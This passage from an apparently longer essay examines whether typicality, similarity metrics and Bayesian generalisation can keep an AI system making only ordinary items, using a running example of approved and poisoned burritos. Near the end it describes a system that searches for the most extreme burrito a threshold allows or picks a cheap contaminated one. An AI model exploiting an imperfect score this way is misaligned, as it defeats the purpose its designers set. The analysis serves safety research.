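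Points with many neighbours of this kind can also arise by chance. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. Skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100, because a few points became neighbours of very many others. Across 50 real data sets, skewness correlated with the number of dimensions at .62.

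The nearest-neighbour test is therefore good evidence against a map in two or three dimensions, but not against metrics in general. In a high-dimensional space, a category name can be close to all of its members, but a point with no particular meaning can be too. Radovanović and colleagues note that such hubs do not appear when neighbours are defined as points within a fixed distance of each other. This is a reason to prefer a distance limit to a rule based on nearest neighbours.

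### A metric for any table of ratings

A metric can do much more than place a category name near its members. Suppose we choose a distance for every pair of different points, in any way we like, as long as each distance is symmetric and lies between 1 and 2. The distance from a point to itself is zero. The triangle inequality then always holds, because for any three different points,

d(a, c) ≤ 2 = 1 + 1 ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

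If two of the points are the same, the inequality holds automatically. Different points are never at distance zero, so the distance also meets the stricter definition of a metric that Decock and Douven insist on.

Now take any table of typicality ratings and rescale them so that 0 is the lowest possible rating and 1 the highest. Give each instance a point, give each category a point of its own, and set the distance between instance x and category C to

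d(x, C) = 2 − typicality of x in C.

These distances lie between 1 and 2. We can set all the remaining distances to 1.5. The result is a metric that reproduces every rating in the table exactly, since subtracting a distance from 2 gives the rating.

A fixed metric can reproduce the guppy ratings that contradicted the rule for combining categories. If people rate a guppy .5 as a pet, .6 as a fish and .9 as a pet fish, it lies at distances of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1 from those three categories. A burrito rated 0 because people know it contains botulinum toxin lies at distance 2 from "burrito", even if it is otherwise identical to one at distance 1. The metric can reproduce a rating whether it reflects an average, an ideal or knowledge of a toxin.

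The construction can also reproduce similarity ratings. Instead of using 1.5 for every pair of instances, we can rescale their similarity to run from 0 to 1 and subtract it from 2. If the similarities among Jamaica, Cuba and Russia are .9, .9 and 0, the distances are 1.1, 1.1 and 2, which satisfy the triangle inequality because 1.1 + 1.1 is greater than 2. This is the same remedy as adding a constant to the ratings, since 2 − s is 1 plus the dissimilarity 1 − s.

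This list of numbers can also be represented as points in a space with coordinates, as any finite metric can. If the points are numbered, each point's coordinates are its distances to point 1, point 2 and so on. The new distance between two points is the largest difference between their coordinates on any one dimension. The triangle inequality ensures that no such difference exceeds the original distance, and the difference equals the original distance on the dimension that records distances to either of the two points, so the new distances are the same as the old ones.

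For any table with one typicality rating for each instance and category, some metric reproduces the ratings, even if similarity judgments violate every metric axiom. So the argument that no metric space can capture typicality fails.

### A burrito that is not in the table

A metric of this kind can't predict the typicality of a burrito that nobody has rated. Keeping every distance between 1 and 2 guarantees that the ratings fit, but it also stops any distance from constraining another. Suppose a new burrito is at the minimum distance of 1 from an approved one, which is at a distance of 1 from the category. The triangle inequality still allows the new burrito to be up to 2 from the category, so its typicality could be anything from 0 to 1.

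Short distances between instances would make typicality predictable. If the new burrito were 0.1 from the approved one, their distances from the category could differ by at most 0.1, so the new burrito's typicality would be between .9 and 1. But someone would have to know that the two burritos should be placed that close together.

The same problem affects Taylor and colleagues' idea of forbidding large jumps to keep a system from deluding itself in a virtual reality. If the distance between any two different states is between 1 and 2, the triangle inequality can show at most that a jump has a length of at least 1, which is true of every step.

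Multidimensional scaling can produce a space with short distances and few dimensions, but collecting the ratings is expensive, since 100 burritos form 4,950 pairs. *Cheaper Spaces* (2024) describes attempts to train neural networks on human similarity judgments so that they can place new stimuli in the space. These methods are still expensive and don't generalise widely beyond their training stimuli. The space fits the ratings less well than a metric with a point for every rating, because it has few dimensions, but it couldn't predict anything without that restriction.

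### One pair, two answers

A metric assigns one number to each pair of points, so it can't reproduce two different answers about the same pair. It can match one direction of an asymmetric comparison, which is all that typicality needs, or the average of the two directions, but it can't match both.

Context is a more serious limitation, because a metric with a single point for "burrito" has to give it the same typicality in every situation. Suppose people rate a burrito with a lot of sauce as .9 typical for dinner at home and .3 typical for a day's hike. The best compromise is .6, which is wrong by .3 each time. A system that admitted anything above .5 would pack the burrito for the hike, although people consider it a poor example of what to take.

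We can restore the fit by adding a point for each context. "Burrito for dinner" and "burrito for a hike" become separate points, at distances of 1.1 and 1.7 from the burrito with the sauce. The distances never change, so this is still a fixed metric, and the proof shows that it can hold as many points as we like. It can reproduce the South American perspective on birds in the same way, with one point for birds as North Americans see them and another for birds as they imagine South Americans see them.

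But the metric doesn't determine which point the system should use. If a user asks for a burrito and mentions a bus leaving in ten minutes, something else has to work out that portability matters. Choosing the point amounts to specifying what Medin and colleagues call the respects for similarity. The number of points also doubles with each yes-or-no fact about the situation, so ten facts give 1,024 contexts, each of which would need its own ratings. A context that nobody had thought of would have no point.

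Context can also change how similar two instances seem to each other, as when black and white became more similar once red was on the screen. A fixed metric could reproduce this only if each instance also had a separate point for every context. The same colour, or the same burrito, would then be at least 1 unit away from itself in another context. The metric would still be mathematically valid, but its distances would no longer show whether two points represent the same physical object.

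The argument against a fixed metric is therefore stronger if it relies on context rather than on the axioms. People judge the same instance of the same category differently in different situations. A metric with one point for each instance and each category gives the same answer in every situation, so it must be wrong in some. Adding points can correct the answers only if the system has another way to recognise the situation. Engineers can still use a fixed metric for one user with one purpose, such as a canteen that always serves lunch, provided that the metric can also handle new burritos.

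### Biases, weights and other measures

Instead of adding points, a designer can modify the distance, for example by adding a bias for each item. Several of the methods for asymmetric data that Rodgers and Thompson survey keep a symmetric part and add something similar. Their own example uses the members shared among 41 divisions of the American Psychological Association. If a division with 100 members shares 50 of them with a division of 1,000, the overlap is 50% of the smaller division and 5% of the larger. The sizes of the divisions are enough to explain the asymmetry.

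A bias can also explain a violation of the triangle inequality. Suppose Jamaica and Cuba are 4 apart, Cuba and Russia are 4 apart, and Jamaica and Russia are 7 apart. If people subtract 2 from every dissimilarity that involves Cuba, their answers are 2, 2 and 7, which violate the inequality because 2 + 2 is less than 7. But then Cuba should also seem unusually similar to Norway and Japan, which seems unlikely and is easy to check. A bias works better for "fruit", which is close to nearly all the fruits, and it lets a flat map represent a category name that is the nearest neighbour of every member. Biases that stay the same in every context can't reproduce changes in typicality.

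Changing weights can reproduce such changes. They can also explain Jamaica, Cuba and Russia if people think about geography when comparing Jamaica with Cuba and about politics when comparing Cuba with Russia. Suppose Jamaica and Cuba differ by 4 in politics only, Cuba and Russia differ by 4 in geography only, and Jamaica and Russia differ by 4 in both. If politics has a weight of 0.1 in the first comparison and geography has a weight of 0.1 in the second, both distances are 0.4. With equal weights of 0.5, Jamaica and Russia are 4 apart, which is more than the sum of the other two distances and so violates the triangle inequality. Each set of weights gives a metric (or at least a pseudo-metric), so the violation appears only when we combine distances calculated with different weights.

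Yearsley and colleagues object that this explanation is post hoc, which was also the problem with the weights fitted to the choices about Austria. They make a similar complaint about Krumhansl's suggestion that people sometimes compare things in only part of the space, because her model has no rule for when they do so or which part they use. A system with changing weights needs the same information about the user's situation as a system with a point for every context. But it needs fewer numbers, because one weight for each dimension applies to every burrito, including new ones.

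The remaining option is to use a measure that isn't a metric. Some of the methods in Rodgers and Thompson's survey represent similarity as a network with directed distances, like a town with one-way streets. Tversky offers the ratio model as an alternative to the contrast model:

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)].

The ratio model divides the salience of the shared features by that same salience plus the weighted salience of the features that only one object has. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, as before, the variant's similarity to the prototype is 5 / 6.6 ≈ .76, and the prototype's similarity to the variant is 5 / 8.4 ≈ .60. Unlike the contrast model, the ratio model gives every object a similarity of 1 to itself, so an exact copy of an approved burrito counts as a perfect match.

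A distance measure can reproduce the coincidence effect by keeping additivity and giving up the triangle inequality. One such measure raises the difference on each dimension to a power p below 1, adds the results, and raises the total to the power 1/p. The small mild burrito and the large hot one differed by 4 on each dimension, and people's ratings implied a distance of 9. A p of about 0.85 gives this distance, and differences along a single dimension still add up. This measure penalizes burritos that are odd in several ways at once more than the weighted sum does.

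Yearsley and colleagues favour a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. In their simplest illustration, each country is a line through a single point, and the similarity of two countries is the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. If Jamaica and Russia are at right angles and Cuba lies halfway between them, Cuba's similarity to each is 0.5 and their similarity to each other is zero. This violates the multiplicative inequality, since 0.5 × 0.5 is greater than zero. But the angles themselves satisfy the ordinary triangle inequality, since 45 + 45 = 90. Whether these similarities violate the triangle inequality therefore depends on how one converts them into distances.

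Hahn et al. (2003) discuss a measure based on the length of the shortest computer program that turns one representation into another, instead of distance in a space. The measure is asymmetric, because deleting the text of *Hamlet* takes a much shorter program than writing it on a blank page. It can also apply to things that nobody has rated. But if a burrito's representation lists its ingredients, "add botulinum toxin" is a very short program, so the poisoned burrito would count as very similar to the clean one.

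## Generalising from a few examples without a distance

A system can judge a new burrito without measuring how far it is from the approved ones. It can list the rules the user might have in mind, work out how probable each one is, and add up the probabilities of the rules that admit the new burrito. In 2001, the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people generalise in roughly this way. Each rule, or hypothesis, picks out a set of things. If X stands for the examples and y for something new, then

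P(y belongs | X) = the sum of P(h | X) over all hypotheses h that contain y.

Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, illustrate the sum with someone who knows that Singapore and Cairns are in the tropics and wonders about Brisbane. Of the ten ranges of latitude she considers, five contain both cities, and four of those five also contain Brisbane. If she finds the five equally probable, she should think there is an 80% chance that Brisbane is tropical. (It isn't.)

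Some hypotheses are usually more probable than others. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, P(h | X) is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is how plausible h was before the examples, and the likelihood is how probable the examples would be if h were correct.

### Shepard and Tversky in one formula

In Shepard's argument, the person who ate an unfamiliar fruit calculates the same sum, and her hypotheses are intervals on a line. His exponential curve is therefore a special case of the formula.

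The hypotheses can be any sets, not just intervals. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum told people that a computer program accepted the number 60 and asked which other numbers it would accept. They considered 50 more likely than 51, although 51 is closer to 60. Both 50 and 60 are even and multiples of ten, so more of the plausible sets that contain 60 also contain 50 than 51.

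If we treat membership of each set as a feature, the formula becomes a version of Tversky's ratio model. Let E be the features of a single example and N those of the new instance, and let f add up the weights of the features, where a weight is a prior times a likelihood. Then

P(new instance belongs | example) = f(E ∩ N) / [f(E ∩ N) + f(E − N)].

This is the ratio model with a weight of 1 on features that only the example has and 0 on features that only the new instance has. Tversky had to assume unequal weights to get an asymmetry, but here they follow from the calculation, because only sets that contain the example are still possible.

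The earlier variant and prototype share five features, and the variant has one of its own while the prototype has four. With equal weights, the probability of generalising from the variant to the prototype is 5/6, or .83, and from the prototype to the variant it is 5/9, or .56. This matches Tversky's finding only if people who judge how similar a is to b are generalising from a to b. If they are generalising from b to a, the predicted asymmetry is reversed, and the formula doesn't determine which they do.

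The zero weight is a drawback in the burrito problem, because "contains botulinum toxin" is a feature that only the new burrito has and so has no effect on the result. The poisoned burrito loses probability only if some hypothesis, such as "burritos that are safe to eat", includes the approved burrito and excludes the poisoned one.

### Working out 3, 5, 13 and 19

Tenenbaum and Griffiths usually assume that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If a hypothesis contains |h| things, each has a probability of 1/|h| of being drawn, so n examples from it have a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ. This gives the size principle, by which smaller sets get higher likelihoods and their advantage grows with every example.

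For the number example, suppose only numbers from 1 to 100 are possible. The prior weights in this table are invented, and are higher for simpler rules.

| Rule | Size | Likelihood | Prior weight | Probability after the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 20 | 40% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 10 | 55% |
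| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 0.1 | 5% |

The likelihoods favour the odd numbers from 3 to 19 over all odd numbers by about 950 to 1, which outweighs a prior of 5 to 1 for the broader rule. But they favour the bare list even more, by 26 to 1 over the odd numbers from 3 to 19. With equal priors, the list would have a probability of 87% and a new number such as 7 would have only a 13% chance of belonging to the concept, so the prior has to give the list less weight than the rules.

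Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, describe this trade-off between priors and likelihoods as a way to prevent both over-generalising and under-generalising. The definition of a conservative concept required simplicity and smallness but did not specify how to weigh one against the other. Bayes' rule provides a way to weigh them, although the weighting depends on the chosen prior.

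### Numbers chosen before anyone labelled them

The 950 to 1 ratio is valid only if the four numbers were drawn from the concept. In Arbital's version, one person asks about seven numbers and the other says whether each belongs. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 came up because the first person asked about them. All four rules predict the same seven answers, so each has a likelihood of 1 and the prior probabilities don't change.

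Psychologists use the term "strong sampling" for drawing examples at random from the concept, and "weak sampling" when the concept does not affect which items appear. With the same prior weights, the two assumptions give very different results for new numbers.

| New number | Probability under strong sampling | Probability under weak sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 40% | 92% |
| 21 | 0.2% | 77% |

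Under weak sampling, caution has to come from treating wrong acceptances as worse than wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance is k times as bad as a wrong rejection, a system should accept something only if its probability of belonging to the concept is above k/(k + 1). With k = 100, the threshold is about 99%, so the system accepts 7, 11 and 17 and rejects 9 and 21.

A commenter on Arbital proposed the same hundredfold penalty, but here it applies to the chance of being wrong about the new burrito, not to errors among the labelled examples. A system that gives only 2% probability to the rule "burritos that are safe to eat" will still reject the poisoned burrito, because the rules that admit it have at most 98% of the probability.

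The same commenter suggested that conservative concepts may amount to detecting ambiguity, as in "knows what it knows" learning, where a system must report that it doesn't know instead of guessing. The simplest version accepts a number only if every remaining rule does. With the first three rules in the table, this version again accepts 7, 11 and 17. With the bare list included, it accepts nothing new, so someone still has to exclude the list or make it improbable. Combining penalties can also exclude too much. Under strong sampling, 7 has a probability of 95% and fails the 99% threshold.

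### Four Australian beers

A user who seeks out five burritos to show a system is closer to strong sampling than one who labels whatever is in the kitchen. But five burritos from one restaurant aren't a random draw from all burritos. Navarro and colleagues describe someone whose first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. If she treats them as independent draws, she has strong evidence that all beer contains between 4% and 5% alcohol, but Duvel, a Belgian beer, contains 8.5%.

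They therefore suggest a mixture, in which an example is informative with probability θ and otherwise could have been anything:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h| if h contains x, and 0 if it doesn't,

where N is the number of things that might have come up. Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling and 0 gives weak sampling. In the number example, with N = 100, a θ of .2 reduces the preference for the odd numbers from 3 to 19 from 950 to 1 to about 40 to 1.

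The sampling assumption also determines whether the absence of something counts as evidence. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* compares two models of a learner who never hears a certain kind of sentence. The strong-sampling model gives such sentences a probability near zero, while the other model, which learns only from labels, doesn't treat their absence as evidence. Similarly, the lack of poison in five burritos is evidence about what the user wants only if the user could have picked a poisoned one if the concept allowed it.

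Teachers choose examples differently again, because they think about what a learner will conclude. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* treats their choices separately from random draws. A teacher with the odd numbers from 3 to 19 in mind would probably include 9 or 15 to rule out primes.

### How people play the number game

In Tenenbaum's number game, eight people saw one or four numbers that a program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, slightly higher for 8 than for 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave powers of two ratings near 1 and all other numbers ratings near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, their ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three units outside the range of the examples.

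When mathematical rules fitted the examples, people seemed to prefer the most specific rule that was also psychologically simple. This preference is close to the definition of a conservative concept, and people showed it without being asked to be cautious. In a related experiment, people who saw three Dalmatians labelled "blickets" took the word to mean Dalmatians, not dogs in general.

Tenenbaum's full model explained 91% of the variation in the ratings. Without the size principle it explained 74%, and a version that used only the narrowest rule explained 47%. He calls that version "too conservative" when there is just one example, or when many rules of similar size fit.

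Eight people is a small sample, and a larger data set gives the size principle less support. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used people's answers for 255 sets of one to four numbers. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a model's predictions diverged from those answers.

| Model | Divergence from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian model | .36 |
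| The same model with two parameters fitted to the data | .30 |
| Without the size principle | .33 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | .60 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | .66 |

Dropping the size principle from the standard model did not worsen the fit, while relying on a single hypothesis nearly doubled the divergence. These data support adding up many hypotheses much more clearly than favouring small ones. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found broad support for the principle across varied data sets, but described the case for treating it as a law as "far from conclusive".

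Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the task to o1-mini, a language model from 2024. It rarely accepted anything beyond a single example, and the highest-likelihood rule described its behavior best. Later models may behave differently.

### More examples, narrower or wider?

Strong sampling implies that extra examples within the same range should make people less willing to generalise beyond it. Navarro and colleagues tested this with 22 students, who saw, for instance, temperatures at which a bacterium survives and judged whether it would survive at others. Extra examples lowered ratings outside the range by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In a second experiment with 20 people, the drop was 3.0 points.

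When the researchers fitted θ to each person separately, most people fell between weak and strong sampling, usually nearer to weak. Some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random, but the story made no difference. Navarro and colleagues think this hint about where the examples came from may have been too subtle.

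Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found a larger effect that could change direction. People saw rectangles containing a line, whose height or position determined the category. They saw either four examples of the category or 12 covering the same range. One experiment, with 300 people, used only these examples. Another, with 382, added four examples of a contrasting category. The table shows how much seeing 12 examples instead of four changed people's acceptance of new items just outside the range.

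| | Yes-or-no or either-or choices | Probability ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One category | −13.3 points | −12.4 points |
| Two categories | +7.4 points | +2.0 points (not reliable) |

The Bayesian model with strong sampling predicts only the narrowing, and the exemplar model predicts only the widening, since each stored member adds to the category's total similarity. Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that people assume strong sampling when they see one category but not when they see two. In a third experiment, telling participants a different story about how the examples had been selected removed the widening.

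A user who shows a system five burritos and five non-burritos is presenting two categories. If the system generalises from two categories as humans do, showing it more burritos may not make it more cautious. The variety of the non-burritos might also matter. Bosch, in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, found that more varied contrast examples reduced generalisation, but only for properties that some of the target items lacked.

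### Good examples and extreme ones

The probability that something belongs to a concept isn't a measure of its typicality. Someone who is certain that the rule is "primes from 3 to 19" gives both 7 and 17 a probability of 1. Navarro and colleagues leave it to future work to model how people learn which members are more typical.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed a separate measure of how representative an instance x is of a category h:

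R(x, h) = log [P(x | h) / the average of P(x | h′) over the alternatives h′],

where more plausible alternatives count for more in the average. A representative instance is one that the category would often produce and the alternatives seldom would.

For example, there are seven powers of two up to 100, including 1. Suppose the alternatives are even numbers, squares and cubes, all equally plausible. The number 32 is even but is neither a square nor a cube, so the ratio inside the brackets is about 21. The number 64 is all three, so its ratio is only about 1.2, which makes 32 the better example of a power of two. This agrees with Rosch and Mervis's finding that typical members have little in common with neighbouring categories.

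The measure can also give high scores to extreme examples. Suppose burrito lengths follow a bell curve around 20 centimetres and sandwich lengths one around 14, both with a standard deviation of 3. A 20-centimetre burrito has a ratio of about 7, while a 29-centimetre one has a ratio of nearly 3,000, although burritos of that length are about 90 times rarer. The ratio keeps rising with length, so the highest scores go to whatever is least like the alternative, which may be nothing like an ordinary instance. The students who preferred exaggerated figures showed the same pattern.

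### Where the hypotheses come from

Anyone who uses a distance has to decide which differences matter. The Bayesian account instead requires choosing hypotheses and priors, which can be just as hard. Tenenbaum's model of the number game contains 5,083 hypotheses. He modelled them on the groups that best explained people's similarity ratings for the numbers from 0 to 9, and he also used similarity ratings to group the objects in the Dalmatian example. Both models therefore still rely heavily on human similarity judgments, but use them to define sets instead of distances.

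The modeller also has to choose the prior. Tenenbaum split the prior probability equally between mathematical rules and intervals, but a prior with 90% on mathematical rules fitted Bazigaran and Sohn's data best. Using a different prior for each context could also reproduce the context effects that a single set of distances can't. But the theory doesn't determine how the prior should change, so this approach has the same weakness as attention weights fitted afterwards.

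Even the size of a set is hard to define outside the number game. If one real burrito in a thousand is contaminated, the set of safe burritos is 99.9% as large as the set of all burritos, and five clean examples favour the safe set by only 1.005 to 1. If we count every burrito a machine could make, and half of those would be toxic, the same five examples favour the safe set by 32 to 1. The size principle therefore helps exclude toxic burritos only if we also count burritos that nobody normally makes.

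The Bayesian account separates choices that a distance combines, so an engineer can examine the list of hypotheses, the prior, the sampling assumption and the penalty for errors one at a time. The engineer can also apply the result to burritos that nobody has rated. Researchers are trying to rely less on hand-picked hypotheses. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a neural network trained first on the predictions of Tenenbaum's model and then on people's answers, to find out what that model fails to predict.

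*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) takes another approach, using hypotheses written in ordinary language. There are too many possible hypotheses to guess at random, so the system must generate them from the examples. Such a system could propose "burritos that are safe to eat" without a list of toxins from its designers, but it would still need a way to determine which burritos are safe.

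## Typicality as a limit on what an AI system may make

An AI system with a typicality limit could use a large language model to predict human ratings, because such models learn from text that contains a lot about food, furniture and birds. If the model's scores matched people's ratings, engineers wouldn't have to collect human ratings for each new burrito.

### Robins and penguins in language models

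A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related uses tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually measure how similar two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) checked whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is by this measure. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from the studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

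The match with human typicality was weak. BERT, an early and fairly small model, reached a rank correlation of .38, and most models designed to generate text stayed below .15. But when Shani and colleagues had a program group the items by their embeddings, the groups agreed with the human categories much better than chance (about .55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The embeddings separate birds from furniture, but how close a bird's embedding is to that of the word "bird" is a poor guide to how typical people consider it.

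These results concern only one score, the closeness of an item's embedding to the embedding of the category's name. A prototype model would instead measure closeness to the average of the category's members. People use the word "furniture" in different sentences from "chair", which may push the two embeddings apart for reasons unrelated to typicality. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

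Earlier tests gave similar figures. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) lists average correlations of .29 for word2vec, an older kind of embedding, and about .40 for the larger versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Asking a chatbot for ratings seems to work better. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at .60 to .64. That is about the correlation expected between a single Sicilian student's ratings and the average of a large group.

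Those ratings concern broad categories such as fruit, but a burrito maker has to choose among kinds of burrito. In a study closer to that choice, Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, drinking glasses and fir trees. They gave the same task to eight open models, most of them small and all now old. The best model's top answer matched the kind that came most readily to people for only 25% of the things. When the models had to pick the more typical of two kinds, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best of them was right 73% of the time for things with few kinds and 61% for things with many.

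The models also generated made-up kinds. About 18% of the time, even the most reliable one produced expressions that never occur in a very large collection of Italian web text. It had apparently learned the pattern of "five-armed candelabrum" and then listed one with 13 arms. A system that relied on such a model to list ordinary burritos might include some that nobody has ever made.

### A nine with two kinds of loop

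Cosine similarity is the same whichever object comes first, unlike the comparisons Tversky studied. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) replaces it with a version of his contrast model that a network can learn. The network stores a set of features, each a vector of the same length as an object's embedding. An object has a feature if the dot product of its embedding and the feature vector is positive. These results show which features two objects share and which only one of them has. The network learns the weights θ, α and β from data.

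Tversky's similarity had mixed results in two older networks, the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 gave 44.9% accuracy at identifying bird species with Tversky's similarity and 36.0% without it. Retraining the whole network almost eliminated the advantage (83.7% against 83.6%). A GPT-2 trained from scratch with Tversky's similarity predicted text somewhat better than the ordinary network and had about a third fewer parameters, but one of the versions that started from GPT-2's published weights did slightly worse.

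In the trained networks, α was greater than β, so features found only in the instance counted for more than features found only in the prototype. That is the more cautious direction for a typicality limit. But Doumbouya and colleagues measured how well the networks classified images and predicted text, not whether their similarity scores matched people's typicality ratings.

They also trained a network on handwritten digits and displayed its prototypes as pictures. The prototype for nine has both an open loop and a closed loop at the top, and the prototype for seven has both a serif and a bar across the middle. The prototypes appear to combine features from all the ways people write a digit. A system that drew a nine as similar as possible to its prototype could therefore draw one that nobody writes.

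### One odd trait in a hundred

An average can be unlike any real member even if the category has a single centre and no incompatible features. Suppose burritos vary in 100 independent traits, such as length and saltiness, and each trait follows a bell curve. We measure each trait in standard deviations from its average, and let typicality fall with the straight-line distance D from the point where every trait is average. If z₁ to z₁₀₀ are a burrito's traits, then

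D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀².

Each of these squares is 1 on average, so an ordinary burrito has a D² of about 100 and lies about 10 from the centre. Nine in ten burritos lie between 8.8 and 11.2 from it, and fewer than one in a thousand lie within 7.8.

The burrito at the exact centre gets the highest score, yet nobody has eaten one like it. An ordinary burrito has about 32 traits more than one standard deviation from average, including four or five more than two, while the central burrito has none. A score based on distance does not reveal this, because the central burrito is closer to ordinary burritos (about 10) than they are to one another (about 14).

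A perfectly average burrito is probably harmless, but one with a single extreme trait may not be, and the score can miss that too. If one trait of an ordinary burrito is moved to 5 standard deviations from the mean, that trait adds 25 to D² and the other 99 add about 99, for a total near 124. About one ordinary burrito in 20 exceeds that total, so a limit that admits 95% of ordinary burritos also admits about half of the burritos altered this way. Yet only about one ordinary burrito in 17,000 has any trait that extreme. Taylor and colleagues' tiny screwdriver could pass the same way if it was normal in everything except size.

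Variation in the other traits hides the extreme one. With ten traits instead of 100, the same change gives a D² of about 34, which only about one in 5,000 ordinary burritos exceeds. Real traits are often correlated (longer burritos are usually heavier), so there may be far fewer independent traits than measured ones.

An engineer can also limit each trait separately. A rule that rejects any burrito with a trait beyond 3.5 standard deviations excludes every burrito with a trait at 5, and only about 4.5% of ordinary ones. On its own, this rule would accept a burrito with all 100 traits at 3.4, which is about 34 from the centre. It therefore makes sense to use both limits, though neither constrains a trait that nobody measures.

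### The best score, a good enough score or a random draw

The danger of an imperfect score depends on how the system uses it. The system could make whatever scores highest, choose from everything that passes a threshold according to some other goal, such as cost, or draw at random from what passes. These methods give very different results for the 100-trait burritos when the distance limit admits 95% of ordinary ones.

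| How the system chooses | Chance that some trait is more than 5 standard deviations from average |
|---|---|
| The highest score | None |
| A random draw from the ordinary burritos that pass | About 1 in 35,000 |
| A random draw from every combination of traits that passes | About 1 in 5,000 |
| The smallest burrito that passes | Certain |

To make the smallest burrito that passes, the system can set the other 99 traits to their averages and put all the allowed deviation into size. Size can then be √124, or about 11, standard deviations below average. The threshold is the same as for the random draws, but the system is now searching for the most extreme burrito the threshold allows.

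Making the highest-scoring burrito leaves no room for another goal, but it relies heavily on an accurate score. If predicted scores and human ratings follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, something that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected rating r × z standard deviations above average. The best of a million random candidates scores about 4.9 standard deviations above average. With ChatGPT's correlation of about .62, its expected rating would be 3.0 above average, and with a correlation of .15 it would be 0.7. These figures are optimistic, because the correlations come from familiar words. A system that searches among strange objects may find ones whose scores are far too high, like the altered panda picture that a classifier labeled a gibbon. And for a category with several clusters, such as hot and cold burritos, the highest score may fall in the empty space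 between them.

A random draw is the safest of the three against loopholes that a search would find, but its risk also depends on the set it draws from. In the table, a draw from ordinary burritos is about seven times less likely to have an extreme trait than a draw from every combination that passes. The gap could be much larger for real burritos, since most of what a machine could make has never been served to anyone.

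### Oak, 95% of the time

A language model could supply the random draws by answering requests for an example. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested how varied such answers are by asking 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word examples of 96 kinds of thing. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In an older survey of American students, 31% named an oak first.

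Across the 20 categories the two sources share, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models also almost never gave some ordinary answers. Oranges made up 14% of people's first answers for fruit but only three of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is loose, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

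In practice, drawing an answer from a current model is often close to always taking its top answer. That may be acceptable for a cautious system, since an oak is a safe choice of tree, but the models' top answer is often not the one people would give. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the models and the students had the same top answer in only five of 14 categories. Two-thirds of the students named the United States when asked for a country, presumably because they lived there, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Asking for variety doesn't fully solve the problem. When an earlier set of 44 models were asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

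Engineers can get more variety by raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more common. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that three open models gave less varied word associations than people did, and that raising the temperature made their answers more varied but less like the ones people typically give. The model with the least varied answers hardly changed, going from 1.4 to 2.6 on a measure where people scored 38.4.

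### What raters can't taste

Even perfect predictions of human ratings would not exclude a poison that people can't detect. Raters can respond only to what they see, taste or know, and knowing that botulinum toxin is dangerous doesn't help if they don't know that a burrito contains it. If a clean burrito and a poisoned one give raters exactly the same information, both will get the same rating on average. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't make those averages differ, so training on the ratings doesn't reward a model for telling the two burritos apart.

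The typicality limit then makes picking a poisoned burrito neither more nor less likely, but the rest of the system may change the odds. Suppose 1,000 candidate burritos all look equally ordinary, and ten of them are contaminated by old meat that the supplier sells at half price. A random draw has a 1% chance of picking a contaminated burrito. A system that picks the cheapest burrito above the threshold will pick a contaminated one every time.

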